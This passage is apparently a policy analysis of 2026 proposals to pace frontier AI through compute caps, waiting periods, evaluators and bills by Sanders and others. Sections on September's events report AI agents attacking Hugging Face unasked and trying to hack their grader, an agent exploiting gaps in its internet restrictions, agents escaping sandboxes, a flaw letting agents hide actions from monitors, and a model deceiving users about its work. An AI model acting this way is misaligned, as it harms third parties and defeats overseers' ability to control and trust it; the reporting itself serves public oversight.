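A ceiling on training would barely affect chipmakers, because companies would still want chips for everything else. A freeze on the world's stock of chips, however, would be ruinous for them. At the 2.25-fold annual growth that AI 2027 projected, each year's new chips equal 125% of the chips already in use. AI hardware has a useful life of only about five years (Singh 2026, *Inside $1.46 trn AI spending spree reshaping the world's biggest tech firms*), and at that growth rate, the chips that reach the age of five next year make up only about 2% of the stock. If a freeze allowed only replacements, chip sales would fall by more than 95% at first, unless owners scrapped working chips for more efficient ones.

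Companies that already own chips might benefit from the same freeze. The hourly rent of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of 2026, according to an investor's data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Rents rose even though the supply of chips was growing quickly. Under a freeze, scarcity could make existing chips more valuable, as it does taxi licences when a city stops issuing them.

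AI companies could also raise their prices. In the worked example, a company that lost 30% of its sales volume would have to charge 43% more to restore its revenue. A company that did this alone would lose customers to its rivals, but if every company were capped, the rivals wouldn't have the chips to serve them.

Companies behind the leaders stand to gain from a ceiling on training, since a rich rival could no longer outspend them on a single run. Companies with efficient algorithms would also gain. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under 10^26 FLOP, so a ceiling above that would constrain it less than a company whose plans depend on enormous runs. Elon Musk's xAI was aiming for a million GPUs to train its latest models, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026) reported in April. But even xAI could rent out computing power it couldn't use for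 training, since Musk's companies already rent some of theirs to Anthropic.

Complying with rules costs money, and big companies can spread that cost over more sales. The blog Tech Trenches argues that government testing, a resident evaluator and a compulsory wait before using new models are costs that Anthropic can afford after raising $81 billion in its share offering. A company still trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with far less money.

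Companies not covered by a limit could also use the compute that covered companies give up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half. If a cap applied only to those five, they would want to rent out the chips they couldn't use, which would lower rents for everyone else. Capping the supply of chips would instead raise rents.

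### Could a slowdown help the companies?

MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) argue in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* that the leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, each buy vast amounts of compute in the hope of a permanent lead. Neither dares to stop while the other continues, even though the improvements keep getting smaller and the bills keep getting larger. MacCarthy and Klaus expect opposition to data centres to make compute scarcer and training more expensive, which would leave each company with less to fear from its rival's next model. Both could then spend less on training and use their chips for inference, which brings in the revenue.

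The argument also rests on a suspicion that the industry is building too much. The research firm Gartner estimated in October that companies would spend $7 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion from it. If so, local opposition might "save them from themselves", as the analyst Paul Kedrosky put it.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. Halving its spending on research compute would have saved about $3 billion and given it a profit of about $2.3 billion, provided that its customers had stayed. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the company's slower growth in the third quarter on models that compared badly with OpenAI's. This suggests that a company risks losing customers if it cuts research spending while its rivals don't. If every company cut at once, far fewer customers would have a reason to move.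 This makes the argument stronger for a binding limit on training than for the shortage of data centres that MacCarthy and Klaus have in mind, because companies can still outbid each other for the available chips during a shortage.

Vlad Galabov, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, disagrees, and told a conference in April that AI companies could earn more if they had more compute. Events in the third quarter support his view. Demand exceeded Anthropic's capacity, so it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts, and this was a main cause of its operating loss. Slower building would make such shortages more common. It can also leave companies with chips they have nowhere to plug in. The Week says this risk is already growing, as Goldman Sachs expects only half of planned data-centre capacity to materialise in the near term.

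MacCarthy and Klaus believe existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses. They cite spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, which levelled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools. That is weak evidence, since buyers may have been put off by the price or by Fable's rules on keeping customer data, which thezvi also mentions. By thezvi's reading, Anthropic's own business plan is to have AI build better AI rather than rely on existing models, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails.

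MacCarthy and Klaus are also unsure that inference would be a good business. Companies are moving work to cheaper models with downloadable weights, and Goldman Sachs has barred staff who aren't engineers from using advanced AI tools. Investors may be able to tolerate delay, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning after it announced that its next big training run would start at least six weeks late. But index funds had to buy the shares that day, so this is weak evidence.

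### Users, small firms and scientists

Compute shortages have already disrupted AI services. In the spring of 2026, demand for AI agents grew faster than companies could add chips. Anthropic's service for software developers was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, with nearly 23 hours of outages, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026). Established cloud providers aim for 99.99%, which would allow about 13 minutes of outages over the same period. OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, partly to free up chips. Anthropic began metering use during weekday working hours, and Google had already limited free access to its Gemini 3 model, according to Tech Brew's *the great compute crunch* (2026).

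Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that a lasting shortage would raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller, cheaper ones. It says the harm would be temporary, because efficiency improves so fast that a small model soon matches today's best. A compute limit could do less harm than this if it moved chips from research to customers. Most of Anthropic's chips were busy with research during the spring shortage, so such a rule would have shortened the queues. A cap on whole data centres or on the supply of chips, by contrast, would lengthen them.

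Small firms have suffered most from chip scarcity so far. Cloud providers that used to rent out chips without long commitments now often want contracts of several years, with up to 30% paid in advance. One startup backed by the investor Y Combinator needed 120 GPUs for two months and couldn't find a suitable contract. Microsoft asks customers who want its newer Nvidia chips to rent at least 1,000 of them for a year, according to Exame's *Startups sufocadas* (2026). In India, firms renewing one-year H100 contracts face price increases of 50% to 70%, a cloud company told Mint (*Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*).

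Customers cause some of the scarcity themselves. Exame also cites a report that 95% of the GPU capacity reserved by thousands of organisations was idle, because they had bought too much for fear of running short. If governments announced a freeze a year ahead, they would probably set off a much bigger rush to buy.

A limit would also hurt scientists outside the companies. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that research groups without industrial amounts of compute can't reproduce or challenge what companies claim about their best models. Higher rents for compute would make this worse and leave the public with fewer independent checks on the systems that a limit is meant to make safer. Compute shortages also squeeze long-term work inside the companies. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term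 research, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. Safety research could easily be squeezed in the same way under a plain rate cap, which is an argument for reserving a share of compute for it.

The cost to the wider economy is hard to estimate because the gains lost would mostly be future ones, which nobody can measure yet. The cost so far would probably have been small, since the Bank of England estimates that AI has added only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth since early 2024. To illustrate what opponents of AI rules fear, *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) cites an estimate that regulation of all kinds reduced economic growth by about 0.8% a year between 1980 and 2012.

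Theory doesn't settle the question either. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an economy in which owners can't fully stop AI systems from diverting resources. In one example, people are best off with about 14% less AI capacity than competing companies would build. When the model has two sectors instead of one, more capacity can be better than less.

Most proposals include exemptions. Scher and colleagues would allow specialised uses, and the "hardwired" pause would allow scientific preserves. The law Amodei wants would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic's own rule requires it to wait 14 days before using a new model to make later ones more capable, but exempts safety and security work. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety.

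Low thresholds make exemptions harder to define. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute that criminals would need for attacks using small AI models with the compute that ordinary work uses. A threshold low enough to stop the attacks would also disrupt protein-structure prediction, call-centre transcription and much else.

An exemption also doesn't protect people from a rule's effect on prices. If governments froze the supply of chips, a university laboratory far below every threshold would still pay more for them. To protect the laboratory, governments would have to reserve some computing power for research at a fixed price, or limit how the largest companies use their chips instead of limiting the supply.

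## What have AI companies and chipmakers said and done about limits?

A cap on whole data centres would leave AI companies paying for chips they couldn't use, and a freeze on the supply of chips would wipe out most of Nvidia's sales, so both have reason to resist. Even so, in 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for a slower pace, Anthropic put off a training run, and OpenAI stopped training its best models for eleven days. No leading AI company appears to have endorsed a cap on computing itself. Their proposals concern how capable a model may become, how soon a company may use it, and what outsiders may see, so a company could follow all of them and keep every chip running.

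### The staff letter

In June 2026, Amodei asked the US government to require safety testing and to take the power to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic had also made a first pledge to slow down, but only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

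On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, according to Fortune (2026). They included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

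The signatories asked for the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They named no method, so people who wanted compute caps and people who thought them useless could both sign. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company but placed the need for it "at some point in the future", as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement among industry leaders that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that no company could risk slowing down alone.

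### September: an essay and a pause

In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ABC News reported in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) that OpenAI paused some of its training in August. In early September, Pachocki said he hoped the whole industry would slow down, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). The next day, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, set out the company's request for compulsory national safety rules based on what models can do and promised support for state laws until Congress acted.

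In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which agents acting as a group attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

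Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He thinks an extra year or two would be valuable now because today's models deceive and cheat, which gives researchers something to study.

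Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all supported Dario Amodei's call to pace the frontier, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. But industry leaders disagreed about how to do it. Amodei wanted government regulation, while Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace themselves safely, Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also preferred to rely on independent evaluators and advisers.

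OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models around 20 September. During a training task that involved searching for information, an agent had found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access and used it to query a public chatbot. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

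This is probably the closest that a leading company has come to the temporary pause that the AI Futures Project proposed, in which chips may serve only outside customers. OpenAI halted both reinforcement learning on its frontier models and internal use of them, so the models weren't speeding up its research during those days. But OpenAI alone decided what the pause covered and when it ended, and it said nothing that would show outsiders how many of its chips stood idle. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, reported that their earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after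 security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it follows human wishes and more often deceived users about what it had done. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, calls this a rare case of a major company dropping a release for safety reasons.

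### Two proposals on 30 November

By November many people in Washington and San Francisco liked the idea of pacing, but Anton Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) that no one knew what it meant. Until that changed, he argued, opponents would attack supporters for things they didn't want, and supporters would promise benefits that no actual mechanism could deliver. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI both became more specific on the same day.

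Amodei's second essay outlined a law with five principles. Companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model or using one internally, whereas many existing rules apply only from release. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as sale, according to the summary in HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The third principle would require embedded evaluators, the fourth would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the fifth covers pacing in general.

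Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) recounts. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself, with safety work exempt. It also delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. And it held back the general release of some newer models until it was better at detecting misuse.

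In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit: "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman added that AI far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control, even if it were perfectly aligned. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that he called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, and admitted that wanting limits was not a natural position for him. OpenAI has not yet named a threshold, a number or anyone to enforce the limits.

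### What the companies offer in place of a compute cap

OpenAI wants to base its thresholds mainly on perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of a text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as somebody choosing between two equally likely tokens, so a lower figure is better. It is a direct conversion of the pre-training loss described earlier:

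perplexity = e^loss

Developers can watch the loss fall during a training run and stop at an agreed level, without having to draw out a model's abilities in a test. But companies would need to measure the loss on the same text and keep that text out of their training data.

Perplexity doesn't capture what happens after pre-training. If the losses that Kaplan reported for OpenAI's models use natural logarithms, GPT-4.5 has a perplexity of about 2.40, and GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have about 2.46. A regulator who looked only at perplexity would have judged GPT-4.5 the most capable of the four, although o3 scored 12 points higher on the capability index. OpenAI says that perplexity should be used alongside other evaluations, but for models that owe their abilities to reinforcement learning, a regulator would have to rely mostly on those other evaluations, which are easier to game.

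OpenAI would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor the model, since models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. This condition is sensible because monitoring is how a company would notice other problems. Under it, a developer that solves monitoring can proceed at full speed.

The effect of a waiting period depends on how often a company produces new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. The table assumes, for illustration, that a company finishes a new frontier model every 48 days and starts using it in research as soon as the rule allows.

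| Wait | Who proposes it | Newest model available for capability research |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic, for itself | The latest model for 71% of the time, otherwise the one before |
| 60 days | Amodei, as the legal minimum | One model behind for 75% of the time, otherwise two |
| 90 days | Amodei, before any extension | Two models behind for 88% of the time, otherwise one |
| Nine months | AI Futures Project | Five or six models behind |

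Anthropic's own rule is therefore mild, while the legal rule would keep the newest model out of capability research until its successor existed. Neither would stop older models from doing the same research on the same chips. Like the nine-month rule, both would slow companies most if AI began to improve itself quickly, which is when Amodei wants companies to slow down.

Amodei presents embedded evaluators as the way to verify other commitments, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some large banks. The evaluators don't slow anything directly. In September, twenty-two company scientists, academics and independent experts, including Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, similarly recommended that governments place auditors in frontier companies. thezvi reports that companies have so far given evaluators less than the promised employee-like access, because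 even a company with nothing to hide about safety has trade secrets.

AI companies have also offered disclosure. OpenAI has decided to publish its models' perplexity over time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September, reports three measurements: how much of its research AI does, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from 1% in March, on a scale designed by Epoch AI. About 30,000 agents were at work on the main internal platform at any moment. The company screened more than a billion of their decisions in August and blocked over 21,000, or one in 47,000.

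The compute figures matter most for a speed limit. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. When work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability, so the true safety shares are probably a little higher.

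The AI Futures Project's proposed floors are shares of all compute, so this figure needs converting before the two can be compared. In the first half of 2026, at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending went on training, research and internal use. If the July week was typical and the categories match, safety research had about 4% of the company's chips (0.06 × 0.66). That is close to the 5% that Gan assumed. It is also just under the AI Futures Project's safety floor, which would start at 5% and end at 25%. These figures rely on Anthropic's own categories and calculations. A regulator can't set a minimum share without a figure like this, though, and none was public before September. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies coordinate on pacing, but hasn't said what share it would accept as a rule.

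### Why none of them asks for a cap on computing

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first of these reasons is a strong argument against a slowly rising compute ceiling, since developers would keep building and the benefits would still arrive. He objects more directly to limits on inputs, saying that companies could game them. Kaplan attributes most recent progress to better algorithms, which also suggests that a limit on training compute would slow companies less than it appears to.

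OpenAI's reasons are less explicit. It wants rules based on capability and says shared standards must leave room for different technical approaches. A cap measured in FLOP would favour whichever approach needs the least compute.

Both companies also have commercial reasons. Anthropic owes hundreds of billions of dollars for chips that a cap on data centres might leave idle. But self-interest doesn't explain the whole pattern. A ceiling on the compute used for each model would probably hurt Anthropic less than rivals that rely on larger runs, so a company that wanted only to handicap its competitors might well have asked for one. Most likely, Anthropic's leaders really do doubt that such a ceiling would work, though they may also fear that a regulator would later lower it.

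Amodei does support limits on computing in China. He wants the United States to keep its export controls in place while it seeks cooperation on safety, and his second essay backs three bills on chips, including the Chip Security Act. In effect, he would restrict China's hardware while regulating how American companies use theirs.

### The conditions

In most of these offers, the company wants its rivals to join. Anthropic said so outright in its early pledge. OpenAI makes the same point about its September pause, which it says came "at a real competitive cost" when it didn't know whether other companies followed comparable standards. It proposes common standards that don't put cautious developers at a disadvantage.

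Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Even with these conditions, the least careful developer can still influence how careful OpenAI is. A legal minimum for safeguards would remove most of that pressure, which may be why OpenAI now asks for one.

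Anthropic's steps in November were different because it took them alone. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of that lead over China. The real loss is probably smaller, since the company's researchers kept improving algorithms and its existing models during the delay. Google didn't slow down, and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

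Amodei also makes keeping the American lead a condition. He says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A slowdown long enough to use up the lead would break that condition unless China slowed down too.

The law may also be an obstacle. Amodei notes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support. The obvious difficulty is antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google privately agreed to delay their next models, customers could argue that they had formed a cartel. A statute that imposed the same delay on everyone would avoid this problem, and a specific exemption might too.

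### Lobbying, elections and Nvidia

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, responded to the second essay by saying that Anthropic's lobbyists wanted Congress to pass a law covering any model trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, according to the Korean news site OhmyNews. That threshold would determine who the rules apply to, but wouldn't cap anyone's compute. Sacks argued that the law would sweep in smaller companies, and that a startup which adapted an open model of that size would take on "the full weight of the regime". He called it regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes regulation to serve itself.

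OhmyNews adds that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, so a threshold at that level would cover the companies that matter. But if most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26, as Kaplan's figures suggest, that threshold would exempt most of them, including some at the frontier. The complaint about startups is more serious. Amodei says the law should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and by late 2026 a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is well short of it. Lawmakers could narrow the law's reach with other tests, such as the developer's revenue or total research spending, or by exempting firms that only adapt somebody else's model.

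Industry money has gone to both sides in elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped to launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose separate AI rules in each state. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman was one of the two men who signed OpenAI's call for limits in November, but he had also funded a campaign against many of the state laws that OpenAI said in September it would support. Amodei opposes a federal law that would broadly stop states from regulating frontier AI, and he doesn't want compliance with new rules to protect companies from lawsuits.

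Chipmakers have said much less about pacing, but Nvidia has firmly opposed one tool for enforcing it, a remote off-switch built into chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." that such a switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. His main example was the Clipper chip, which the American government proposed in 1993 for use in telephones. It encrypted calls but let the government obtain the keys. Researchers found ways round it, and the government abandoned the plan. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese buyers, because China's internet regulator had questioned it days before the post about possible backdoors in its H20 chip.

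The security argument is strong against a secret remote switch, because anybody who stole the means to use it could shut down many data centres at once. It is weaker against the timed location checks described earlier, and Nvidia seems to partly accept this. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had developed software that customers could choose to install and that could help show where a chip was.

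Reber accepted only features that the owner controls, which he compared to the functions for finding or wiping a lost phone. This rules out almost everything useful for a speed limit, because the limit has to bind the owner. A metered licence that the owner could switch off would be no better than a promise to obey the limit. If Nvidia held to this position, it would add the licences and off-switches described earlier to its chips only if a law required them.

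### Marketing or a real cost?

Most critics of Anthropic's proposals see them as a way to beat competitors. OhmyNews points out that the second essay followed Google's launch of Gemini 4, which by some assessments outperformed Claude at coding. HotAir's writer, who is openly hostile, argues that outside auditors would come from a network of safety organisations tied to Anthropic by money and personal relationships. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video startup Argil, objects more generally that Amodei, who says a great deal about aligning AI, says nothing about aligning the officials who would control its kill switch.

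The dates can be read either way. A company that had just lost its lead would gain from slowing everybody down, but it would lose by delaying its own next model while Google kept releasing new ones. Under Amodei's outline, government agencies would do the testing or license the organisations that do it. This would stop Anthropic from choosing its own auditors, but it wouldn't guarantee their independence, because there are few qualified evaluators.

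Tech Trenches makes the most specific criticism, that nobody can verify the delay, because no outsider saw the original November date or will see when pre-training begins. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay earlier, in its 26 October filing for the share listing, where it said it had recently chosen to put off pre-training a new model by more than a month and listed this among the risks to investors. After the listing, the same delay was presented as evidence of safety leadership. Meanwhile, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 came out before the shares began trading on 19 November. Tech Trenches does accept that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

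That concession matters more than the blogger suggests, because Anthropic told investors about the delay five weeks before Amodei presented it to the public, in a document where exaggeration could lead to lawsuits. The filing doesn't show how long the run would have been delayed anyway, since the company may have needed to strengthen security regardless of its views on pace. Embedded evaluators could settle the dates if Anthropic let them publish their findings, but it redacted much of METR's evidence in October.

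Amodei answers the charge of self-interest by saying that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead. His clearest example is Mythos, a model that the company held back from February to June, probably losing "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", which is at least consistent with asking for a law. In his September essay he acknowledged that people had accused the company of hype and regulatory capture for years.

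Critics on the other side think the companies are offering too little. thezvi supports nearly all of Amodei's principles but doubts that the audits and risk reports would constrain companies, and suggests that a determined company could game them. thezvi also wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. Amodei's stated fear of authoritarian states would not apply to such a pause. The other two objections, that AI is too beneficial to stop and that companies can build it safely, would still apply, but Amodei hasn't said whether they would be enough on their own for him to oppose it.

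## Would governments adopt a limit and keep it?

The waiting periods and thresholds that AI companies offered in 2026 are not binding until a legislature passes them into law. The closest proposals to a legal limit on computing are two bills that Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced in the US Congress. One would stop companies from building data centres, and the other would stop them from training large new models.

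### A freeze on data centres

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed several other laws. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, his partner in the House, described it as a "reasonable pause" in AI development, according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. They intend it to slow AI as well as to protect the neighbours of new sites.

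A site would count as an AI data centre if its owner used it to develop or run AI models at scale. It would also count, whatever its computers were for, if it could draw more than 20 megawatts, enough for about 20,000 H100s, and had either liquid cooling or server racks that take at least 20 kilowatts each. The ban could therefore cover a large liquid-cooled supercomputer used for weather forecasting.

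The bill's ban on upgrades would probably make it illegal to replace server racks with faster ones, because the bill treats racks as part of the data centre. An ordinary construction ban would let owners swap old chips for faster ones. The bill doesn't define an upgrade, though, so a company could argue that replacing a broken chip with a newer one is a repair. On a strict reading, the moratorium comes close to freezing American compute, which in Gan's formula stretches 18 months of research to about 32. Existing data centres could still run at full speed, and companies could still move chips from serving customers to research.

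The bill would also ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws, which partly addresses the complaint that a domestic ban would only push construction abroad.

The freeze would last until Congress passed laws that meet a long list of conditions and expressly end it. One condition is that the government review AI products before release. Others cover job losses, sharing the wealth from AI, electricity bills, the environment, subsidies, union labour and local consent to new sites. Only the review deals directly with dangerous abilities, and it applies only to products a company releases. A company could still keep a powerful model to itself and use it to build the next one, which is the practice Amodei most wants to slow.

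Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in June (Ocasio-Cortez's office, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Broadband Breakfast counted nine Democratic co-sponsors (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The Associated Press had already judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026).

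### A pause on large models

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September, comes much closer to a total cap. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more integer or floating-point operations. Counting integer operations stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by switching to a simpler number format. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules, and its secretary would adjust the threshold every year.

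Leading developers can pass that threshold within days, so the pause would probably stop the next model from each of them. It wouldn't limit computing speed or the number of chips anyone owns, and a company could train as many models as it liked just below the threshold. The pause would also bar companies from modifying or fine-tuning the systems it covered. Taken literally, this would prevent a company from retraining a model to remove a dangerous flaw.

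The permanent part of the bill depends on a system's abilities, not FLOP. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also outlaw any system with a "precursor" trait that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the first trait listed is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and that the sponsors have said today's models can already automate it. If so, the bill would make it illegal even to possess the leading companies' current systems. Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, but the wording does seem to support its reading.

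Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might back. Such a ban would govern what companies use their chips for, so auditors would have to determine the purpose of each AI agent's work, which is the hardest thing to check.

Outside Congress, Kirsten Stade of CASSE, a group that campaigns for an economy that doesn't grow, presented a "Limits to AI Act" in Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026). Stade argues for it by citing both the fear of losing control over AI and data centres' pollution and use of electricity and water. The concerns about data centres would be easiest to turn into a limit on power or water, but a power limit restrains computing only loosely.

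| Measure | Limits computing speed? | Limits growth in compute? | Limits the training of one model? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Moratorium Act | No | Yes, within the United States, if new chips count as an upgrade | No | Introduced in both chambers |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No | No | Yes, at 10^25 operations, until the new department has rules | In committee in both chambers |
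| Casar's "skinny bill" | No | No | Only if the training counted as self-improvement | An idea for the next Congress |
| Local moratoria | No | Only where a blocked site isn't built elsewhere | No | In force in many communities |

Bills lapse if Congress hasn't passed them by the end of its term in early January. Sanders intends to revive the superintelligence bill in the new Congress, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

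### Power bills, jobs and capability

Democrats won both chambers in November, when data centres were on many local ballots. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that about 33 restrictive measures passed, out of about 45 local measures on data centres in a count cited by Tom's Hardware. By Ocasio-Cortez's count, more than 100 communities in 12 states had already adopted moratoria by March. Opposition also crosses party lines, with both Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, opposing data centres, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

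Opinion about AI itself looks just as one-sided, though the evidence is thinner. In a column for The Atlantic, which Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026) summarises in Ukrainian, Sanders wrote that 91% of Americans think AI needs safeguards, 74% distrust the heads of AI companies, and 73% fear that AI could threaten human survival. An advocate picked these figures, and almost anyone can agree to "safeguards", from people who want a warning label to people who want a ban. The figures also don't measure how much voters would give up for a limit.

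Landes argues that a town voting against a server campus is deciding about permits and costs, not AI research. Utility bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure drove most of the votes. A company can deal with those complaints by paying for its own power plant or building somewhere remote, without computing any less. Companies have already made voluntary commitments on power supply and infrastructure costs under the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. If the pledge works, it could calm voters while compute keeps growing.

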